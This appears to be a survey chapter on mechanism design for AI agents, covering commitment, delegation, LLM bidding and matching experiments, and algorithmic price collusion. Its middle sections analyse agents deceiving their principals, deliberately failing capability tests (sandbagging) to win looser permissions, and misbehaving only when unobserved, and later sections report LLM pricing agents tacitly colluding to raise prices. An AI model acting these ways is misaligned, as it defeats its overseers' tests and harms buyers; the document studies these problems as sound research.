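The theorem assumes that the seller knows the right distribution and that the buyer's value stays the same. If the value changes over time, the best contract may not be constant, according to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025). The paper also studies a broader class of games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It concludes that a leader who assigns probabilities to the follower's possible types can probably gain by learning, but that a leader who considers only the worst case generally cannot. When a buyer's values are correlated over time, limits on commitment can determine whether changing prices is profitable, according to *Dynamic Pricing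 with Limited Commitment* (2021).

Agents also have to believe a promise. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) cites a 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell that a leader can lose all the benefit of committing if the follower observes its action with even slight errors. A follower that is sure what the leader will do treats any contrary observation as an error, so the leader gains nothing by acting differently. A platform that wants agents to rely on its pricing rule would therefore have to let them check the rule itself rather than infer it from a few prices.

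A platform that cannot commit to future terms may still keep its promises if breaking them would leave it worse off. In the model that Ekmekci and colleagues study, a principal deals with a very large number of agents, some with low costs and some with high. The principal can commit to terms for only one period at a time, but every agent sees whether it keeps its promises. If it breaks its promise to one agent that has revealed low costs, the others stop revealing theirs.

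The threat works only while there is something left to reveal, so in the best arrangement low-cost agents come forward a few at a time. The principal pays each one more than its costs for several periods, and then only its costs. The principal would prefer to pay the whole reward at once, since it can be sure of keeping its promises for the current period, but high-cost agents might then pose as low-cost ones, take the money and leave. If everyone is patient enough, the arrangement works exactly when the information still to come is worth more to the principal than the cost of keeping its promises. A marketplace for AI agents could support such an arrangement by publishing how each client has treated agents in the past.

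### Agents with unknown goals and abilities

In the pricing models, the seller knows that the buyer wants to pay as little as possible and lacks only one number. Someone who delegates work to an AI agent may know neither its goals nor what it can do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes using the economic theory of delegation for such cases, including when one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor doesn't see everything its subagents have read and done, and checking it all would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

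Rauba and colleagues sort deceptive behaviour by AI agents into the two standard problems of principal-agent theory. An agent that secretly works against its principal is a case of hidden action. One that behaves well until it has gained trust is a case of hidden information, because it conceals its type. This classification suggests remedies, such as better monitoring for hidden actions and better screening for hidden types, but the paper leaves the design of the mechanisms to future research.

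In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and how much it can find out. The designer commits to rewards or permissions that depend on what the agent reports, which can be a test result, and the agent then acts. A good mechanism has to deter lying and disobedience both separately and in combination, as when an agent pretends to be weak and then does something dangerous.

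The main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but cannot pass a test that is beyond it. Under this assumption, a version of the revelation principle still holds, and the designer has fewer lies to deter than in the standard theory.

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. Suppose an agent decides how large a change to make to a piece of software. The right size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent sees it. An agent with bias b wants a change larger than the right size by b. Its ability c is the largest change it can make. The designer wants to keep the average squared error low and can only set a cap on the size of changes.

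If the designer knows the bias and the agent can reach the cap, the best cap is 1 − b. The cap binds whenever the right size is above the cap minus b, and the agent then makes a change equal to the cap. The cap should therefore equal the average right size in those cases. That average is halfway between the cap minus b and 1, so the cap must be 1 − b.

Now suppose there are two possible agents, a weaker one with an ability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.4, and a stronger one with an ability of 1 and a bias of 0.1. The best caps are 0.6 for the weaker agent and 0.9 for the stronger one. The designer can test for ability and allow changes up to 0.9 only if the agent passes. The stronger agent has no reason to fail on purpose, since that would get it a tighter cap. The weaker agent would like the looser cap but cannot pass the test. The designer therefore does as well as if it knew both the ability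 and the bias.

If the biases are the other way round, the stronger agent should get the tighter cap, 0.6. But it could then deliberately fail the test to get the weaker agent's looser cap. To prevent this, the designer must give agents that show more ability a cap at least as loose as the others'. If the two agents are equally likely, the best such rule gives both the same cap, about 0.71, so the test makes no difference. The average squared error is then 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the designer knew which agent it had and 0.064 with no cap.

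Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, testing works as well as full knowledge would. If bias rises with ability, testing doesn't help, and it is best to give every agent the same permissions. If bias first rises and then falls, some agents of middling ability share a cap, and those that prove very high ability get a looser one.

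The designer's promise also matters more when stronger agents are more biased. In that case, a designer that had promised everyone a cap of 0.71 would want to tighten it as soon as an agent showed high ability. An agent that expected this would hide its ability, as the patient buyer hides its value. When stronger agents are less biased, each agent already receives the cap the designer would choose after learning its type, so the designer has no reason to change it later.

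The model assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with ability. A developer is unlikely to know this about a new kind of system and cannot learn it from a test of ability. The results also depend on what the designer can observe and control. A designer that could later see both the agent's action and the right one could reward the right action directly and would not need to rely on caps.

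Having several agents can also help, partly because the designer can make training rewards very large without spending money on them. Bergemann and colleagues show that if different types of agent hold different beliefs about the other agents, the designer can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium by scoring the agents' reports about one another. They present this result as a benchmark. It requires detailed knowledge of the agents' beliefs and does not rule out other equilibria in which the agents collude.

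### Whether AI agents have stable preferences

The ratchet effect depends on types that persist. If the value a buyer places on an hour today did not help predict the value tomorrow, and the seller already knew how values were distributed, the buyer would have no reason to hide today's value. The theory of testing likewise assumes that the agent has the same goals after the test as during it.

Rauba and colleagues argue that rationality is a more suitable assumption for AI agents than for people, because developers train agents to optimise explicit objectives. But an agent trained on an objective does not necessarily pursue it. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that training can leave a system with preferences that are hard to infer from its rewards. They use "preferences" as shorthand for coherent and stable choices, whatever produces them, and expect commercial pressure to make AI systems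 more coherent. They also note that an agent's preferences usually have to be defined relative to its instructions.

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 suggests how much an agent's instructions affect the prices it sets. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), the model played an expert who sells one of two treatments to customers who cannot tell which they need. The experiment covered 600 simulated one-off markets, with three sets of market rules and four versions of the prompt. With competing sellers, the model charged 8 for either treatment when told to be self-interested, but 2 for one and 6 for the other when told to care about efficiency. Its prices often differed from the theory's predictions for the objective it was given.

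The agent's type in these markets therefore depended partly on instructions that its owner could quickly rewrite. A platform that had learned the type from earlier rounds would then have to learn it again. However, the experiment changed the instructions on purpose, so it does not show whether the model's preferences would drift under fixed instructions.

An agent's owner may be patient even when the model is not. An agent that treats each purchase as a separate task behaves like a buyer with d = 0, and a seller that learns can exploit it. The owner can prevent this by telling the agent to refuse any price above 4, just as users of bidding agents can gain by misstating their values to those agents.

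Agents can come to hold back without anyone planning it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove the systems they catch misbehaving, the systems that misbehave only when nobody is checking are more likely to remain. Selection can then produce the behaviour that the theory predicts for a strategic agent, even if no system understands that its test results affect how people treat it later.

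## Whether language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes

A proof that telling the truth is a dominant strategy shows what an agent should do. The results on learning and the ratchet effect also assume that agents recognise their own interest and pursue it. A language model may misread the rules, reuse a strategy that suits a different game, or accept an even split when it could have got more. In 2026, several research groups put language models into auctions, matching schemes and small markets and compared their behaviour with the theory.

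### Bids in a truthful auction

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Each auction had three agents, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won every auction. Scout's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

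These errors cost nothing because any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65. If rivals had bid higher, a bid of 75 could have missed a profitable purchase and a bid of 100 could have won at a loss. A platform that checked only who won would see no difference between the two models. Thirty auctions with such widely spaced values also provide little evidence of how often the errors would matter in practice.

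Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, used a wider range of values. Three agents bid in a second-price auction, and each agent's value was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The four main models were old, chosen because they still make enough mistakes to study. All four bid too low on average, whereas people in such auctions tend to bid too high. The average underbid was $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

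Each model wrote a short plan before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o underbid by default and hardly responded to the payment rule. It planned to underbid in 60 to 68 per cent of cases, and bid 82 to 88 per cent of the item's value, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In theory, it should bid below the value under the first rule, exactly the value under the second and above it under the third.

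### Making the best choice obvious

People also misjudge sealed-bid second-price auctions, and they do better when the auctioneer uses a rising clock. The price starts at zero and goes up in small steps. At each step, every bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. A bidder who stays until the price reaches their value gets the same result as they would from a truthful sealed bid.

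The auctions differ in how easy it is to see that this is the best strategy. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the clock shows 6. Leaving now yields nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 can't yield less. Once the clock reaches 10, leaving still yields nothing, and staying can't yield more. In the sealed-bid auction, a truthful bid of 10 may also yield nothing, but a bid of 12 could yield almost 10 if the rivals bid very little. To see that 10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare it with 12 against each possible set of rival bids.

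A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where an agent could first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) explains that the clock auction meets this standard and the sealed-bid auction does not. Shengwu Li, the economist who introduced the concept, adds in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that no group of agents in such a mechanism can all gain by deviating together. That limits one form of collusion, though members could still pay one another outside the mechanism.

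In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the average underbid fell with the clock to $0.10 for Claude, $1.20 for Gemini, $0.50 for GPT-4o and $0.30 for Gemma. The agents did not learn when their rivals left, so the clock gave them no extra information about the competition.

Obvious strategy-proofness may not be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which seeing a clock and learning when rivals left both improved bidding, but making decisions step by step had no significant further effect. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) proposes a different standard of simplicity, which the sealed-bid auction does meet. A bidder can find the best bid by comparing each bid only with its neighbours. If the item is worth 10, raising a bid from 7 to 8 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is 7, and the bidder then gains 3. The same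 reasoning supports every increase up to 10.

A platform that has to keep sealed bids can improve bidding by changing its instructions. In the experiment, bids without extra help were too high or too low by an average of $3.20. The error fell to $1.95 when the instructions explained that a bid determines whether an agent wins but not what it pays, and to $1.29 when they described what happens after a winning and a losing bid. Asking the agents to think strategically by predicting their rivals' behaviour made their bids worse. Although the first explanation improved bids, none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point.

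Describing a sealed-bid auction to agents as a clock auction is less reliable than running an actual clock auction. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the instructions for one version of the auction tell agents to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of a rising-clock auction. When Zhu and colleagues tried a clock description, it greatly helped Gemma but harmed Gemini, with no clear effect overall.

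More capable models hardly need such help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by three cents on average in the ordinary sealed-bid auction. But one rewording of the same rule, which described the second-highest bid as a "price to win" set by the other bidders, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which each of three bidders offers two thirds of its value, although this auction was second-price.

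### Matching without money

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, is the best-known mechanism for assigning places without using prices. Suppose students A, B and C apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. A ranks the schools X, Y, Z; B ranks them X, Z, Y; and C ranks them Y, X, Z. School X prefers C to B and B to A, and school Y prefers A to C and C to B.

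1. A and B apply to X, and C applies to Y. X provisionally keeps B and rejects A.
2. A applies to Y, which prefers A to C and rejects C.
3. C applies to X, which prefers C to B and rejects B.
4. B applies to Z, which has a free place. Nobody is left to reject, so the assignments become final.

A gets Y, B gets Z and C gets X. Matching theorists call this outcome stable because no student and school prefer each other to their assigned matches. "Pairwise stable" is a clearer name here because this kind of stability is a property of a single outcome, unlike convergence, recovery or a performance bound.

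Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for the students. A school holds its applicants only provisionally, so a student can try its favourite first without losing its chance elsewhere. The older Boston mechanism makes every acceptance immediately final. Under it, B would take X and C would take Y in the first round, leaving A with Z, its last choice. A could get Y by falsely ranking it first.

Deferred acceptance also has drawbacks. A and C would both like to swap places, but then B and X would prefer each other to their partners, so the outcome would no longer be pairwise stable. The schools may also have reason to lie about their preferences. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), Alvin Roth proved that no mechanism can always produce a pairwise stable outcome and also make truth-telling a dominant strategy for both sides.

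Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. They ran 100 trials for each of 30 combinations of model, preferences and story. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. Deferred acceptance produced a pairwise stable outcome in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting. When the agents instead negotiated freely with partners assigned at random, no setting exceeded 60 per cent. When applicants could choose whom to approach, most settings were below 70 per cent, but in a few the outcome was nearly always stable.

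The agents also ranked truthfully more often than people did. Under deferred acceptance, with two sets of preferences from an earlier study of human subjects, they did so 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 55 per cent for the people. However, only the applicants submitted rankings, so the experiment did not test the other side, which may have reason to lie.

The models' honesty did not always match the theory. In top trading cycles, each applicant points to its favourite place and each place points to its highest-priority applicant. Applicants in a closed loop get the places they point to, and the rest repeat the process. Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy here too, but Gemini was truthful in only about 70 to 90 per cent of cases. It was more truthful under a modified version of deferred acceptance in which lying can help an applicant. Under the Boston mechanism,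 both models often submitted false rankings, and these often got them better places. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the researchers described the market as one for jobs than as one for school or nursery places.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance would help, as the clock did in auctions. An obviously strategy-proof version exists only for some patterns of school priorities, so they used one such pattern, with four students and four schools. The mechanism asks a student whether a particular school is its favourite among those left and, if the student says yes, assigns the place at once.

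| Model | School pairs in the wrong order, full ranking | Wrong decisions, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3 of 210 |

The two columns measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that the step-by-step version is better. Claude also still made a fair number of mistakes with that version. There is clearer evidence that a plain explanation helps. When the instructions for the full ranking also explained that a rejection only redirects an application, the average error across the four models fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

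### What agents know about one another

In a mechanism where truth is a dominant strategy, an agent's best report stays the same if it learns the others' values. In other mechanisms, it can change. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a one-round double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted one price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Truth is not a dominant strategy in this auction, because an agent's own price affects what it pays or receives.

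In one version, the agents learned only the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, and in another they learned the exact figures. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that five of the models each achieved when every agent in the market ran on the same model.

| Model | Order only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
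| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The agents used the extra information to demand more. Suppose an item costs its seller 20 and is worth 80 to a buyer. A seller that knows this may ask for 70, and a buyer that knows it may offer 30. If neither gives way, they lose a trade worth 60. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains if every pair had traded. With exact figures, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades in the markets with wide margins, where buyers and sellers had the most to bargain over.

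This is consistent with equilibrium theory. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, trades are lost because of private information. Without it, efficient equilibria exist, since the buyer and the seller in the example could both name the same price, anywhere from 20 to 80. But if the buyer offers 20 and the seller asks for 80, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so failing to trade is an equilibrium too. The agents had one round and no way to coordinate. They might have learned to moderate their demands over repeated rounds, but the experiment did not test this.

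Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four different models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1). Exact figures still reduced the gains from the auction in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

Bargaining between one buyer and one seller is a more direct test of whether models pursue their own gain, as instructed. If one agent makes a single offer and the other can only accept or reject it, theory predicts that the first takes nearly all the gains from trade. GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction when both agents knew the exact figures. As the seller, it took 97.3 per cent of the gains when it made the offer and 0.4 per cent when the buyer made it.

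With six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, so the prediction is the same. Grok 4.7 still took 98.7 per cent of the gains as a seller that moved first. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains much more evenly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is a completely one-sided split and 1 is an equal one. A designer who assumed that every agent would press its advantage would therefore be wrong about Claude Opus 5.5, at least in this game.

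The best disclosure policy also varied by model when two agents exchanged goods. With two kinds of goods, disclosing exact figures lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98 to 91 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. With ten kinds, beneficial exchanges were harder to find, and disclosing exact figures helped nine of the ten models.

### A market with saboteurs

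*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied a longer-lasting market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of the goods. It lost 1 for every unit it made and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods, so an agent that made two units and exchanged them for one of each other good had a net gain of 4. But either side of a trade could take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers added simple programs that always cheated, and by the end there were 16 of them.

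The agents could always send messages. The researchers compared this baseline with seven additions to it and measured an honest agent's average gain over all 200 rounds.

| Rules | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's own trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
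| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Under mediation, two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that carried it out for both, so neither could cheat. This removes the hidden action instead of trying to make it unprofitable. Contracts set a penalty of 6 for a breach, twice the value of a unit, but the penalty applied only if agents signed. Agents often rejected contracts or let them lapse, and completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with messages alone.

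The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to damage the market, and tried six versions. The strongest reduced honest agents' total gain under mediation by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350. Honest agents' gains stayed positive in every round, and dips after new saboteurs arrived usually faded within 10 to 20 rounds. By these measures, the market kept its performance above a bound and recovered from disturbances.

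However, Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. One early version of the attack seemed to raise honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs added useful trading opportunities, but chance could also explain the rise, in which case the 13.3 per cent loss may be partly chance too. Mediation's lead over messages alone is larger, at 29 per cent, but it also comes from one run with one model.

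### What depends on the model

Across these experiments, agents reached the good outcomes that theory predicts more reliably than they behaved truthfully. The right bidder won the second-price auction despite inaccurate bids, and deferred acceptance usually produced a pairwise stable outcome even when some applicants lied. Mediation did not require honesty once both agents had handed over a trade. Truthfulness varied with the model and the wording of the rules, even when the same proof of incentive compatibility applied.

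Albayaydh and Zhao point out that an organisation could change the incentive properties of its negotiations by upgrading the model behind its agents, and that the change would not be visible in the rules or in who wins. In a market that selects among agents, the mix of models can shift without anyone deciding to upgrade. To detect such changes, a platform would have to test each new model under its actual instructions, assign it values, and compare its bids with those values.

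## How agents learn to collude under rules that are sound for each of them

Under a truthful mechanism, no agent gains by misreporting on its own, but two agents may still gain by misreporting together. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 10 to A and 9 to B, and they bid for it in a second-price auction. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If B agrees to bid 0, A pays nothing and gains 10. A can then pay B 4, so both are better off, and the seller loses 9.

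The agreement is also easy to keep, because B could win only at a loss while A bids 10. Bids of 10 and 0 are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Incentive compatibility also covers only one auction at a time. Agents that meet every day can collude without paying each other by taking turns winning. On B's days, B bids 11 and A bids 0, so B wins and pays nothing. These bids are also an equilibrium. Every two days, A gains 10 and B gains 9, compared with 2 and 0 if both always bid honestly.

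A member of a colluding group can gain by cheating the others. If A and B split the saving of 9 equally, each gets 4.5. If B adds a fake third member, each share falls to 3, but B collects two shares and gets 6. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that this weakness affects any group that gives the item to the member who values it most and divides the whole surplus among its members. Software agents may be able to create extra identities easily, which would make such groups harder to sustain.

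### Mechanisms that groups cannot exploit

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group of agents can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. The second-price auction fails this test because B can help A by bidding 0 without losing anything. In a rising-clock auction, a group's members cannot all gain, but the auction still fails the test because B can help A by leaving at the start, again without losing anything.

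A fixed price passes the test, ignoring ties. Suppose the seller offers the hour for 5, first to B and then to A. Neither agent can change the price or the order by what it reports, and an agent that turns down a price below its own value to help the other ends up worse off. But B buys the hour even though A values it more, and if the hour were worth only 4 to A and 3 to B, nobody would buy it.

Preventing collusion can greatly reduce welfare. *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) studies collusion between a bidder and the party running the auction. Fixed prices that prevent it guarantee at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the best possible welfare if very high values are rare enough (if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate). For some other distributions, they guarantee no fixed share. Similar losses occur when agents share the cost of a service. According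 to *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, requiring only that no agent can gain by lying on its own can allow exponentially more efficient mechanisms in some of these problems.

Group strategy-proofness doesn't cover payments or trades outside the mechanism either. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that when a seller offers several items at a fixed price, colluders can overbid to win more of them. For instance, a group member that doesn't want an item at that price could accept it anyway and pass it to a partner. The seller's revenue stays the same, but bidders outside the group may be worse off.

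### Reward and punishment

Agents can also collude without communicating. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at a high price and 2 a day at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 8 that day, but its rival charges the competitive price from then on. Undercutting therefore gains 3 once and loses 3 on every later day. If each day counts for d times as much as the one before, the later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d), which is more than 3 when d is above 1/2. Sellers who are patient enough can therefore keep the price high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

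In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported that simple programs could learn to do this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each price, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After each round, it replaces the estimate for the price it has just charged with

0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round).

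The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks a price at random instead, but does so less often as training goes on.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. The programs settled at an average price of 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit, about 1.93. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a round, the rival usually cut its price too, and in 98 per cent of pairs both then returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as punishment.

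Further tests cast doubt on that interpretation. A forced price rise also led most rivals to cut their prices, though it took no business from them. The researchers then paired the programs with a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it. The threat of retaliation also didn't make the high prices an equilibrium. A single undercut didn't raise a program's profit in 92 per cent of the original pairs, but a program that planned around its partner's reactions could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such plans.

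These prices returned to their earlier level after a disturbance, but only while the same two programs stayed paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and switched off learning, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximises joint profit. When Calvano and colleagues let rematched programs keep learning, profits partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds.

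### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even if one seller never reacts to the other. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study a market where the cheaper of two sellers makes the sale, costs are zero and buyers will pay up to 1. One seller uses a no-regret method. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution each round.

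Suppose this second seller charges 1 with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and otherwise draws a price between 1/e and 1, in such a way that its price exceeds x with probability 1/(ex). If the learner charges x, it earns x with that probability, so its average profit is

x × 1/(ex) = 1/e,

whatever price it chooses in that range. A tiny change to the distribution can make prices just below 1 slightly more profitable than the rest, so that the learner settles there. It then makes a sale whenever its rival charges 1, and earns 0.37 on average. The rival makes the other 63 per cent of the sales at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

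The result does not depend on the exact probabilities. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of a monopolist's revenue. If the learner also keeps its swap regret low, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution at which neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. The learner would not gain because it is already playing a best response to a seller that never reacts, and the second seller would not gain by varying its behaviour because the learner's swap regret is low.

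Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) showed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers keep their swap regret low. A learning method may therefore be harmless when both sellers use it but still support high prices against a rival that uses a different one.

### Markets that mix language models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when sellers use different language models. Four firms set prices over 200 rounds. Each used a low-cost model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning before it answered. Lee prompted each model to maximise long-run profit and showed it every firm's recent prices, but did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate.

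Each of the eleven combinations of models had 20 runs. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. In the table, a collusive gain of 0 per cent means that firms earned the competitive profit, and 100 per cent means that they earned as much as a perfect cartel would. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Models in the market | Collusive gain | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
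|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
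| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms charged the highest prices when they had the market to themselves, but earned less than competitive firms would have. Their prices usually drifted so far above 2.05 that many customers bought nothing. This is a clear example of why, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns, not every high price set by an algorithm should be treated as collusion.

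Gemini did the most to raise prices in the mixed markets. It always opened at 3.00, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and barely changed them afterward, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. DeepSeek firms obtained 24 per cent of the collusive gain on their own and 87 per cent when they shared a market with Gemini.

The Gemini firms in that market obtained only 59 per cent. They charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and won more customers. After round 30, Gemini firms lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time, so their rivals kept the advantage. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. An authority that fined the firm that had led prices up would often punish one that gained less than its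 rivals.

There is weaker evidence that mixing models changes the overall level of collusion. In the study's main statistical test, none of the seven mixed markets differed reliably from the single-model markets after Lee corrected for the seven comparisons. The effect on convergence is much clearer. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT firm settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

### Reasons for doubt

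These markets are much simpler than real ones, and the Q-learning results depend heavily on details of the setup. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the programs choose among 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the average price fell from 64 to 23 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that Q-learning programs that experiment enough don't collude, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

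Q-learning is also slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds, which would take more than a century if prices changed once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. Language models need no such training, and in Lee's experiment, most markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds.

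Language models are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave DeepSeek-V3.1 two prompts that both asked for maximum long-run profit. With an added instruction not to undermine profitability, prices rose 57 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level. With a reminder that lower prices usually lead to more sales, prices ended slightly below the competitive level.

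Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two patient sellers running the same DeepSeek model charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. With three patient sellers it rose to 36 per cent, but with five it was 3 per cent.

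Those results also vary by model. Two patient sellers running GPT-5 mini charged 57 per cent above the competitive price, and 42 per cent above it when one of them could not see the other's past prices. In Lee's study, the Claude and Gemini markets still showed collusion with four sellers.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the theory that the programs softened competition with each other, but it doesn't show how.

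### What might bring prices down

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, so tacit collusion by programs that never communicate is usually legal, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). The paper adds that regulators who look only for punishment may miss prices that stay high without it.

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that with GPT-5 mini, this instruction lowered prices from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. It was less effective with DeepSeek-V3.1. Even when Garra added a warning that the market was being monitored, six of seven runs with the profit-protecting prompt ended above the competitive price. Firms also have little reason to include an instruction that lowers their profits, and a regulator may be unable to check whether they have.

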